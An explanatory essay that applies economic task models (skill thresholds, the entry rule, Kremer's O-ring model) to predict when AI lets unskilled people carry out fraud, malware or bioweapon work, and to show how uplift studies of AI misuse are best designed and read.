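# Which harmful tasks AI opens to unskilled people first, and what that predicts about misuse

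## Tasks, skill and two ways AI can help someone do harm

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of AI to harm other people. Researchers and governments worry about scams, malware and network intrusion, biological weapons, and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway what a public believes). All four existed before language models, and each takes some skill. AI can help in two ways. It can enable people who could not have carried out these activities before, or it can help people who already could to work faster, better or at lower cost.

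The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, covers both worries. It reports that several AI companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. A state's hackers already knew how to break into networks, so AI did not open this task to them.

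A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose 100 people can carry out a certain fraud and each commits ten a year, for a total of 1,000. A tool that doubles their pace brings the total to 2,000, and so does a tool that enables another 100 people to commit the fraud at the original pace. Arresting 50 offenders would prevent 1,000 frauds a year in the first case but only 500 in the second. In the second case, investigators would also have had no reason to watch half the offenders.

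The two kinds of help also call for different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other states have to deter. The two kinds of help also have to be tested separately. Researchers need to recruit untrained people to see whether AI lets them complete a harmful task, and recruit experts and measure their output to see whether AI speeds them up.

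### Tasks, thresholds and uplift

Labour economists have studied the same question for lawful work, and their vocabulary applies here with small changes. In *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, Autor (2024) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguishes it from a skill, which belongs to the worker. A person or a machine can do a task, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the problem to the customer. A harmful activity also has a task bundle, which is the set of tasks that one person or group must complete for it to succeed.

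Some tasks in a bundle require expertise, so people without the training cannot do them. Autor's 2024 essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, but the guards could not direct aircraft. An economist cares about the pay gap, but for misuse the important difference is who can do the work.

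The skill threshold of an activity is the least expertise someone needs to carry out the whole of it with the tools available. Tax software, for example, lowers the threshold for filing a tax return. Users answer plain questions and the software does the calculations, so someone who could never have filled in the forms can now file. The same software lets an accountant file more returns in a day. This is a speed-up, meaning higher output, lower cost or better quality for someone who could already do the job.

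Some tools help skilled people but endanger unskilled ones. Autor's essay mentions the pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer a great deal of time but puts a home hobbyist at risk of impalement. AI can be similar when its user cannot tell good output from bad. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that less experienced people often gain most from AI, but it also reports results in which AI's help did damage because users lacked the skill to judge it.

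Writers use "deskilling" for two different things. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes both how AI lowers the barriers to activities that used to take specialised skill and how people who rely on it too heavily may lose ability over time. Here the word has only the first meaning. Research on the second, especially in medicine, includes an idea that is also useful for thinking about novices. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes "mis-skilling", in which a trainee who knows too little to check an AI's answers absorbs its plausible errors. An unskilled offender using a chatbot is in much the same position, but has no supervisor.

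Uplift is what a person achieves with AI beyond what the same person achieves with the tools otherwise available, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where HAI is how well people perform with AI and H is how well they perform without it, but with search engines, documentation and ordinary software. The denominator matters a great deal. Say that 5 people in 100 can do a task with no help at all, 20 with the internet, and 30 with the internet and AI. Uplift is then 30/20, or 1.5. A careless study that compared AI with nothing would get 6.

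When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has turned someone incapable into a threat (the new entrant), and they want it to trigger the closest scrutiny. But the flag can appear by chance when the comparison group is small. If 5% of novices could manage the task with the internet alone, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and the flag would appear even though some novices could do the task without AI. When H is above zero, the ratio alone does not show which kind of help AI gave. A value of 2 could mean that experts produced twice as much or that twice as many novices succeeded, so the reader has to know who took part.

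A novice is a person without training in the activity studied, and an expert is a person with that training. A virologist is therefore a novice at writing malware. Studies differ in how much training separates the two, and some "novices" have a science degree.

Research on ordinary work offers plenty of evidence about whether AI speeds up people who can already do a task, but less about whether it lets people do tasks they couldn't do before. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether AI acted as a "leveler" that helped weaker workers most, an "amplifier" that helped experts most, or an "inhibitor" that hindered experts. In one of the inhibitor studies, software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower, which is a good reason to distrust any users' reports of their own gains.

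The leveler results are only weak evidence that AI lets people do jobs they could not have done at all. *Augment Engineering* (2026) comes close to treating them as proof. It separates "enablement", entering a field one does not know, from "amplification", doing better in one's own, and predicts larger gains from enablement. As support it cites a study in which AI raised productivity by 15% on average, with most of the gain going to less experienced workers. But those workers had already been hired and could do the work, if slowly, so their larger gain was a bigger speed-up.

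An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still has to perform the task, whereas an agent can perform it for them.

### What computers could not do, and language models can

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the standard account of how computers changed work. It defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so was much of the work of bookkeepers and telephone operators. Driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a cheque are not routine, because nobody could write down the rules, although most adults do both with little effort. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell",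 and economists call the resulting obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox. Know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words is called tacit knowledge. A routine task can still be hard to do. Most people find long division by hand harder than recognising a friend, but it is far easier to program.

The model itself is one line:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

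$Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is non-routine labour and $C$ is computer capital, whose price keeps falling. Computers and routine workers appear as a sum, so one can replace the other. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so it becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper. If $\beta$ is one half, quadrupling routine input doubles what the same non-routine workers produce. In this model, computers replace clerks and help lawyers work faster. Autor and colleagues tested the model on American data from 1960 to 1998. They found that routine labour had declined since the 1970s while non-routine analytic and interactive work had grown, most of all in industries that were computerising fast. The model explained 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

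In 2003, computers could give only limited help to someone planning harm. Ordinary software could store a fraudster's list of names and send out thousands of letters, but a person still had to write a convincing letter. Autor and colleagues observed that very few computer technologies could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. They allowed that this might change, adding "(yet)" to their sentence about what computers could not do.

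Language models, which learn from examples of text instead of following rules written by a programmer, do both. Autor's 2024 essay calls AI the inverse of older computers, good at tacit knowledge but untrustworthy with facts and numbers. The claim about facts and numbers has dated, since Bengio and colleagues report gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim about tacit knowledge has held up better. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) describes non-routine cognitive tasks as the main targets of generative AI, and cites an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that such exposure does not turn smoothly into productivity.

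Autor and Thompson think AI has "arguably" overcome Polanyi's paradox, since it acquires tacit knowledge, but in almost all cases it cannot explain that knowledge to people. A model may therefore be able to do a task well but not teach it. If so, an unskilled person gains most on tasks the model can do entirely by itself, and less on tasks a person has to finish by hand.

If machines are no longer limited to routine tasks, some other property must determine which tasks they can take over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that it is whether anyone can measure the result. A technical reason to take this seriously is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. But any such property only separates the tasks a machine can take over from those it cannot. Whether an outsider can then do the remaining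 tasks depends on how hard they are, a question that Autor and Thompson's model addresses.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the leading model at the start of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take an engineer five hours. For its successor, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about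 a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models' judgement lags behind their ability to finish long tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase in a year, and experiments with human volunteers are too slow to keep up. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, came out in December 2025 but tested o1, which OpenAI had introduced in 2024. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which AI had failed to improve novices' performance. They found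 that the models had often given wrong advice; a 2026 model did better on the same kind of question, so the failure was partly due to the models available at the time. Poor results in studies of 2024 and 2025 models therefore don't show the most that novices can do now. The tasks that an activity requires change much more slowly than the models do, which is a practical reason to begin with the tasks.

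## How removing a task changes who can do the job

When a machine takes over part of a job, either the same people as before or a much larger group may be able to do the rest. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) presents a model for distinguishing these two outcomes, built around a rule about who can enter an occupation.

### The entry rule

One of the model's two main assumptions is that expertise forms a ranking. Each task has a number for the expertise it requires, and each person has a number for the expertise they have. A person can do every task at or below their number and none above it. For example, a surgeon can take a patient's temperature, but most people who can take a temperature cannot operate.

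The other assumption is that an occupation's bundle of tasks cannot be split among workers. Each worker must do every task that a machine does not, and a worker who cannot do one of them produces nothing. In Autor and Thompson's example, most professionals file their own travel receipts, even though filing takes little skill, because only the traveller knows what the money was for.

Together the assumptions give the entry rule, which says that the skill threshold is the highest expertise among the tasks people still have to do:

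$$\text{threshold} = \max_{t \in R} e_t$$

Here $R$ is the set of remaining tasks and $e_t$ is the expertise that task $t$ requires. Someone who reaches the threshold can do the hardest remaining task and therefore all the others, while someone below it cannot do that task and so produces nothing.

An activity with three tasks, at levels 2, 3 and 8, needs a person at level 8. If a machine takes over the level 8 task, anyone at level 3 can do the rest. If the machine instead takes over the tasks at levels 2 and 3, it does twice as many tasks, but the activity still needs a person at level 8, who only finishes sooner.

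The table extends the example to a hypothetical 100 people spread evenly between levels 0 and 10, assuming that each task takes an hour and that everyone who can do the activity spends 30 hours on it.

| Tasks the machine does | Threshold | People able to do the activity | Human hours per completion | Total completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 3 | 200 |
| The 8 | 3 | 70 | 2 | 1,050 |
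| The 2 and the 3 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 600 |
| The 3 and the 8 | 2 | 80 | 1 | 2,400 |

Once the machine does the level-8 task, automating the level-3 task as well lets only ten more people do the job, although it doubles everyone's pace. The second-hardest task limits how far automating the hardest one can lower the skill threshold. If the levels were 2, 7 and 8, automating the level-8 task would let only ten more people do the job, instead of 50.

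The same task can be the hardest part of one job and a minor part of another. In their essay on AI, Autor and Thompson point out that proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. Writing a simple program might be the hardest part of a fraud but a trivial part of a network intrusion. An AI that writes simple programs would then let unskilled people commit the fraud, but would only save the intruders some time.

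In the full mathematical version of the model, machines take over the easier expert tasks first and then the harder ones (Autor and Thompson note that the model allows any order). With this order, an occupation's expertise threshold doesn't change until machines take over the hardest task. Then the threshold falls sharply, employment in the occupation jumps, and its wage drops. If AI took over the tasks of a harmful activity in the same order, it would help only experts for a long time, and then unskilled people would suddenly be able to carry out the activity.

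In practice, automation has often worked differently. Early factories replaced skilled handloom weavers and left people the simple work of feeding the machines. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs. But the company now plans to replace more than half a million of these jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid.

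### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost a lot of routine work to computers after 1980. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing calculations, the stockroom tasks that had needed the most training, leaving inventory clerks to count and stock goods.

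The two occupations then diverged. Autor and Thompson estimate that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Inventory clerks, who earned more than bookkeeping clerks in 1980, earned almost $6 an hour less by 2018.

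Employment of inventory clerks rose while their pay fell, which fits better with a growing supply of people who could do the job than with higher demand alone. Online shopping did increase the demand for warehouse work over this period, but that on its own should have raised clerks' pay as well as their numbers.

The accounting clerks are harder to explain. Under the entry rule, removing easy tasks disqualifies nobody, since a person who could do the 2, the 3 and the 8 can still do the 8. In the formal model, employment in an occupation that keeps its hardest tasks stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that lose theirs, so something else must explain the loss of half a million accounting jobs. Autor and Thompson concede that software may plausibly have made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Their model excludes this by assuming that demand is elastic,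 so that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy enough extra to keep its workers busy. This alternative explanation is less of a problem for the inventory clerks, because limited demand cannot explain why their numbers almost tripled.

In lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) add two occupations. Between 1980 and 2018, employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by 249% and their pay by 16%, compared with 49% and 20% in other occupations. Employment of proofreaders fell by 60% while their pay rose by 44%. The taxi figures fit the idea that satellite navigation removed the need to know the streets. But ride-hailing companies also let many drivers avoid the taxi licensing system, so the drop in required expertise may not explain all of the change.

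### Testing the model on 303 occupations

To test the model more widely, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by vocabulary instead of pay. People who often discuss a specialised subject develop words for it that outsiders rarely meet, so a task description with many such words probably describes expert work. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it is rare and nearly always indicates economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is weaker evidence of expertise because it appears in law, medicine, journalism and literature. Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide to the words in American school and college reading, scored each task by the average of its words, and scored each occupation by the average of its tasks.

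The method produces some odd scores. It underrates tasks that experts describe in ordinary words, such as devising tests for materials, and without correction it rates "mop" as a fairly expert word. The researchers reduced these errors with a list of 3,000 words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds, but the examples in their slides still include a score of 11.25 for singing with or without accompaniment and only 4.15 for monitoring aircraft as they arrive, refuel and depart. Managers' scores are less accurate because their tasks are described in vague terms such as "improve efficiency".

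The scores look more sensible across whole occupations. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. These differences shrank to about 14% and 17% when Autor and Thompson adjusted for workers' education, so the score captures something that years of schooling do not.

They then compared government catalogues of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. The catalogues often describe the same task in different words, so the researchers used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and matched tasks whose numbers were close. They counted unmatched 1977 tasks as removed and unmatched 2018 tasks as added. Dispatchers, for example, lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, while proofreaders lost the simple task of placing a proof and its original side by side on a reading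 board.

The results for the 303 occupations fit the model's predictions. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise score was associated with an 18% rise in wages, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower employment over a decade. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. Gaining tasks thus resembles a rise in demand for an occupation, which increases both pay and jobs, while losing expertise resembles a rise in the supply of workers, which increases jobs but reduces pay.

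Changes in an occupation's expertise score alone account for only about 2% of the differences in employment growth. Most of the evidence on employment comes from tasks that occupations lost, and the estimate for the expertise of added tasks is too imprecise to show much. That imprecision matters less for misuse, where the main concern is tasks that AI removes.

A correlation could also have another cause, such as changes in trade. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, which computers tended to remove wherever they occurred. For each occupation, they calculated how its 1977 score would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. As the calculation predicted, relative wages fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and rose where they had been the easy ones.

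The same test gave much weaker results for employment. In the full sample, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on the number of workers. A clear effect appeared only when the researchers left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They excluded these because the model assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines cannot do, and these four came close to losing all their tasks. But employment is the better guide to whether new people can enter an occupation, so the causal evidence is weakest on the question most relevant to misuse.

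The test also uses the average of the remaining tasks, while the entry rule depends on the hardest one, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge. Removing the 2 and the 3 from the earlier example raises the average from 4.3 to 8 but leaves the threshold where it was. Removing the 8 lowers both. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right. The entry rule follows from the assumptions, and the American data moderately support the idea that it describes real jobs.

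### Why counting automatable tasks is not enough

Much of the earlier research focused on how many tasks machines take over. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe two opposing forces. Automation displaces people from tasks, while new tasks in which people have an advantage bring them back into work. Using data on American industries, they attribute the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

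Task models in this tradition assign each task to whichever workers or machines have the advantage in it. No worker has to be able to do the whole bundle, so the models have no skill threshold. They could help estimate how much labour AI would save a criminal group, but they can't be used to determine whether an outsider could now run the same operation alone.

The idea of new tasks helps explain misuse, however, because AI removes some tasks and creates others, such as checking its output. Suppose a machine takes over the level 8 task in the earlier example, but someone has to check its work, which requires level 6. The threshold then falls to 6 instead of 3, and 40 people can do the activity instead of 70. If only an expert can spot the machine's mistakes, the threshold barely falls.

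Studies of AI and jobs often use exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In their slides, Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually equate exposure with job loss. They argue that when an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks, the effect depends on which tasks it loses. Employment rises and wages stagnate or fall if those are the expert tasks, whereas losing the easy ones raises wages and leaves employment flat or falling. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks had similar pay in 1980, but removing all their routine tasks would raise accounting clerks' expertise score by about two standard deviations and lower payroll clerks' score by about the same amount.

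In the example with levels 2, 3 and 8, the exposure score is misleading. Automating the level 8 task scores only one third but opens the activity to 50 more people, while automating the other two scores two thirds and opens it to no one new. An assessment that found AI could help with 80% of the steps in a cyberattack would have the same problem. It would show that AI could save attackers time, but a beginner would still need to manage the other 20%.

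*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) applies the entry idea to today's AI, using 19,265 tasks from 923 American occupations. It separates tasks that AI takes over completely from tasks that people still do but find easier with an AI assistant. The original model doesn't include the second kind. In the example, an assistant that reduced the hardest task from level 8 to level 5 would lower the threshold to 5 without automating anything.

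For each occupation, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate how many more workers would qualify with AI's help. The estimates differ widely even among occupations with almost the same exposure score. The number of newly qualified workers tends to rise with the expertise an occupation requires, but it drops sharply for the most expert occupations. Few people are just short of a very high requirement, so even lowering it a lot qualifies only a few more. This corrects the table above, which spread people evenly across the scale. If an attack requires a skill that almost nobody has, AI could make the attack considerably easier and nearly everyone would still be unable to carry it out.

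These estimates depend on language models' ratings of how much expertise each task takes and how much AI would reduce it. Hosseini and Lichtinger admit that the ratings of AI's effect are hard to validate, but they found that people tend to delegate tasks rated as automatable and ask for guidance on tasks rated as easier with AI. They also cite Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that after ChatGPT's release, advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where it lowered it. This is some evidence that the pattern from the computer era continues with AI, although the evidence is about wages and doesn't directly count new entrants.

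### What carries over to crime

Autor and Thompson could test their model because governments count workers, record their pay and publish lists of the tasks in each occupation. Fraudsters and malware authors do not appear in such records, so researchers cannot check whether the number of these offenders rose while their earnings fell. They have to look for deskilling in other ways, such as asking untrained volunteers to attempt a task. They also have to list the tasks themselves, and a mistake in the list can change the answer. An analyst who overlooks the level-8 task in the example will conclude that anyone at level 3 could already do the activity without AI.

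Crime also requires no license, so in this respect it may fit the model better than lawful work does. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that the expertise a job requires can depend on regulation as well as technology. A nurse with a good diagnostic AI may become able to do some of a doctor's work but still not be legally allowed to do it. Someone who becomes able to commit a crime can start immediately, though they may not want to.

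The single ranking of expertise is harder to defend, since an expert in one field, such as virology, can be a novice in another, such as malware. Autor and Thompson use one scale to keep the mathematics manageable, and note that several kinds of skill would produce only a partial ordering, in which some people rank neither above nor below each other. The entry rule then has to apply to each kind of skill separately. Suppose a fraud requires programming at level 8 and persuasion at level 6. An AI that does the programming opens the fraud to persuasive people who cannot program, but people who are not persuasive enough still cannot commit it. The first newcomers to a crime may therefore be people who already have most of the necessary skills, rather than complete beginners.

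To deal with this problem, Hosseini and Lichtinger extend their model by replacing the single scale with an estimated retraining time between each pair of occupations. A nurse can move into medicine much more easily than into law, even if doctors and lawyers need similar amounts of expertise overall. The same approach would make sense for crime, since a programmer presumably has less to learn before writing malware than a biologist does.

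The biggest problem is the assumption that nobody can split the bundle. Offenders can buy tools from each other or hire someone for a step they cannot do. If a criminal in the example could already buy the 8, the threshold was 3 before AI arrived. An AI that does the 8 may save money, and it may let in people who lacked the money or the contacts, but it does not reduce the skill required. The entry rule still works if $R$ leaves out both the tasks that offenders can buy and those that machines can do. The effect of AI is then any further reduction in a threshold that the market may already have lowered.

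Lawful jobs can also be divided to some extent. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) explains that AI can pull one task out of a weak bundle, while tasks that depend closely on each other tend to stay together. It also cites Gans's argument that AI can change who does what without fully automating anything, by making it easier to pass the necessary context between workers. Accomplices could benefit from this too, but they also have to trust each other, and a stranger who sells a service may be a swindler or a police informant. The bundling assumption should therefore hold best for people who work alone because they are afraid to involve anyone else.

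The model also assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks for people, which is why it fitted telephone operators so badly. This assumption may fail as AI agents improve. If an agent could carry out an entire harmful activity, $R$ would be empty and no skill threshold would remain. The remaining obstacles would be getting access to the agent and getting it to do the task.

Finally, the model treats ability as all or nothing. Everyone above the threshold produces the same amount, everyone below it produces nothing, and machines never fail at the tasks they take over. In practice, a beginner with an AI might manage each step of an activity most of the time. But if the activity has many steps and all of them have to work, the beginner may still fail nearly every time, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

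## Why the weakest remaining step limits the result

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) provides the standard model of activities in which every step has to work. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made its O-rings malfunction. Kremer wanted to explain why workers in rich countries produce so much more than workers in poor ones, but the model applies to any activity in which one mistake can ruin the rest of the work.

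### Multiplying the steps

If an activity has $n$ tasks, and we ignore equipment and the size of the workforce, expected output in Kremer's model is

$$E(y) = B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

$B$ is the value of the output if nobody makes any mistakes, and $q_i$ is the average share of that value that remains after task $i$. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always leaves a flaw that takes 5% off the value. In the examples below, each $q$ is a chance of success, so multiplying them gives the end-to-end success rate, the chance of completing every step. If every $q$ is either 0 or 1, the model reduces to the entry rule.

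In this model, small differences in skill at each step greatly change the chance of finishing. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step activity 36% of the time, compared with 12% for someone who gets each step right 90% of the time.

Kremer lists several facts that fit the model, though he concedes that each could have other causes. One is that secretaries earn more at major law firms than at local law offices, which makes sense if a secretary's mistake can spoil a top lawyer's expensive work. The model also suits some activities better than others. Clothes with slight flaws still sell at half price, and a harmful activity may do some damage even when one step goes badly. In such cases, the chance of complete success understates the danger.

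A novice with a 50% chance of completing each of five steps will complete the whole activity 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 95% for the first four steps but doesn't help with the fifth, the novice will succeed 41% of the time. A second novice starts with the same chances on the first four steps but has only a 5% chance on the fifth. The same help raises the second novice's success rate from 0.3% to 4%. The table also includes an expert, whom AI helps with the same four steps.

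| Person | Each of the first four steps | Fifth step | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novice, without AI | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| First novice, with AI | 95% | 50% | 41% |
| Second novice, without AI | 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Second novice, with AI | 95% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Expert, without AI | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Expert, with AI | 95% | 90% | 73% |

Both novices become 13 times as likely to succeed, because AI doesn't change either one's chance of completing the fifth step, and that chance cancels out of the ratio. But AI adds about 376 successes per 1,000 attempts by people like the first novice, and only 38 per 1,000 by people like the second. A study that reported only the uplift ratio would not show this tenfold difference.

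AI raises the expert's success rate by a factor of only 1.2, but this adds about 143 successes per 1,000 attempts, almost four times as many as for the second novice. Whether AI helps the novice or the expert more therefore depends on whether we compare success rates with and without AI by their ratio or their difference.

The second novice's fifth step is a bottleneck step, the remaining step that most limits overall success. Even perfect help with the other four steps could not raise the novice's success rate above 5%.

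Improving the weakest step matters more when the other steps already go well. Raising the fifth step from 5% to 95% adds about 6 percentage points to the second novice's success rate if the other four steps are each at 50%, but 73 points if they are each at 95%. So novices may arrive suddenly once AI becomes good at the last weak step, as under the entry rule.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to AI and find a similar pattern in firms. Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so firms may need to automate several tasks together and may do so suddenly, even if the machines improve smoothly.

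### What people do with the time AI saves

The example assumes that AI has no effect on the fifth step. Gans and Goldfarb point out that AI can affect it indirectly, because a worker who no longer does some tasks can spend more time on the rest. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

The newsletter writer aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. A worker has $h$ hours to divide equally among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is $a$ times the hours spent on it. A machine then takes over $k$ of the tasks and does each with quality $\theta$. Output rises if

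$$\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k} > \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

The left side is output with the machine and the right side is output without it. If a machine takes over one of five tasks, it only has to do that task 41% as well as the worker did to keep output the same, because the worker has 25% more time for each of the other four. Even a mediocre machine can therefore be useful to someone who is short of time.

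This effect could be large for the second novice, who can now spend five times as long on the fifth step. If the chance of success at that step rose in proportion, it would go from 5% to 25%, and the chance of completing every step would be 20% instead of 4%.

Whether extra time helps that much depends on why the novice is bad at the step. It helps someone who can do the step but is careless or rushed. It helps much less if the person lacks the knowledge, just as an extra hour with a letter is little use to someone who can't read the language. Gans and Goldfarb's model leaves out this difficulty because its worker is equally productive at every task. Tacit knowledge is an intermediate case, because people can acquire it, but usually only with a lot of practice and some way to tell whether they are improving.

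### Trying again

In Kremer's model, a firm cannot make up for bad work on one task by hiring more people to do it. Two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. But a firm can repeat the whole process as often as it likes, and so can some offenders. If each try has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87$$

A novice who will almost certainly fail on any one try is therefore likely to succeed eventually. Without AI, the second novice has a 0.3% chance per try and about a 14% chance over 50 tries. Retrying makes this novice more dangerous with or without AI, but it reduces the uplift ratio from 13 to about 6.

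The 87% figure assumes that each try is independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. This is often wrong for novices. Suppose one novice in 20 knows how to do the fifth step and the other 19 will never work it out. With AI, about 4% of first tries still succeed, but after 50 tries, only the 5% who know the step will have succeeded. An experiment that gave each volunteer one try would find a 4% success rate whether or not the tries were independent, so its result would not show whether the risk after 50 tries was 87% or 5%.

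The calculation also assumes that each attempt takes few resources and that failing has no consequences. If one failure in ten leads to an arrest, the chance of ever succeeding is 29%, even for an offender willing to keep trying indefinitely. Running out of money or materials can also end the attempts early.

People don't always have to start again from the beginning. Kremer describes a version of the model in which work passes through stages and workers can detect mistakes between them. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure. Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. The most skilled workers do the last stages in this version because a mistake there wastes the most work.

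Retrying each failed step can help much more than retrying the whole activity. The first novice, without AI, has a 9% chance of completing the activity at least once in three full tries. If the novice can instead try each step up to three times before moving on, the chance rises to 51%. But retrying steps this way only works if the novice can tell when a step has gone wrong.

### Checking is a step too

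Lists of tasks often leave out checking the AI's work, even though it can determine whether the rest succeeds. Suppose an AI does each of five steps correctly 80% of the time. A user who cannot tell good output from bad accepts the first version of each step and completes the activity 33% of the time. Being able to check raises that to 96% for a user of the same AI who spots every mistake and asks for up to three versions of each step, if the AI's mistakes are independent.

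Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, separate the part of AI's help that depends on the user's skill from the part that doesn't. In their model, a worker's output is

$$p = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

where $S$ is the worker's skill and $u$ is how heavily the worker uses AI, from 0 to 1. The gain $\alpha$ is the same for everyone, while $\beta S$ grows with skill. The last term, $\gamma u$, reflects diminishing returns, since people hand over the easiest tasks first.

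Without AI, an expert with a skill of 8 produces 6 units more than a novice with a skill of 2. If both use AI for everything, this gap becomes 6 times $\beta$, which is 3 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 9 if $\beta$ is 1.5. AI therefore narrows the gap when $\beta$ is below 1 and widens it when $\beta$ is above 1.

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how people use AI as well as on the AI itself. When a consulting firm uses a language model to fill in report templates, $\alpha$ is high and $\beta$ is low, so a senior partner gets little more out of it than a first-year associate. When the firm uses it for advice on a client's strategy, $\alpha$ is low and $\beta$ is high, because the model is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

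Caosun and Aral's formula adds the two gains, so it describes a single task better than a chain of tasks that all have to succeed. But it can help identify the likely bottleneck in a chain. AI can bring a novice close to an expert's level on steps with a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$. The novice will still do badly on steps where AI's help depends mostly on skill, and because Kremer's model multiplies the steps, one such step can limit the whole activity.

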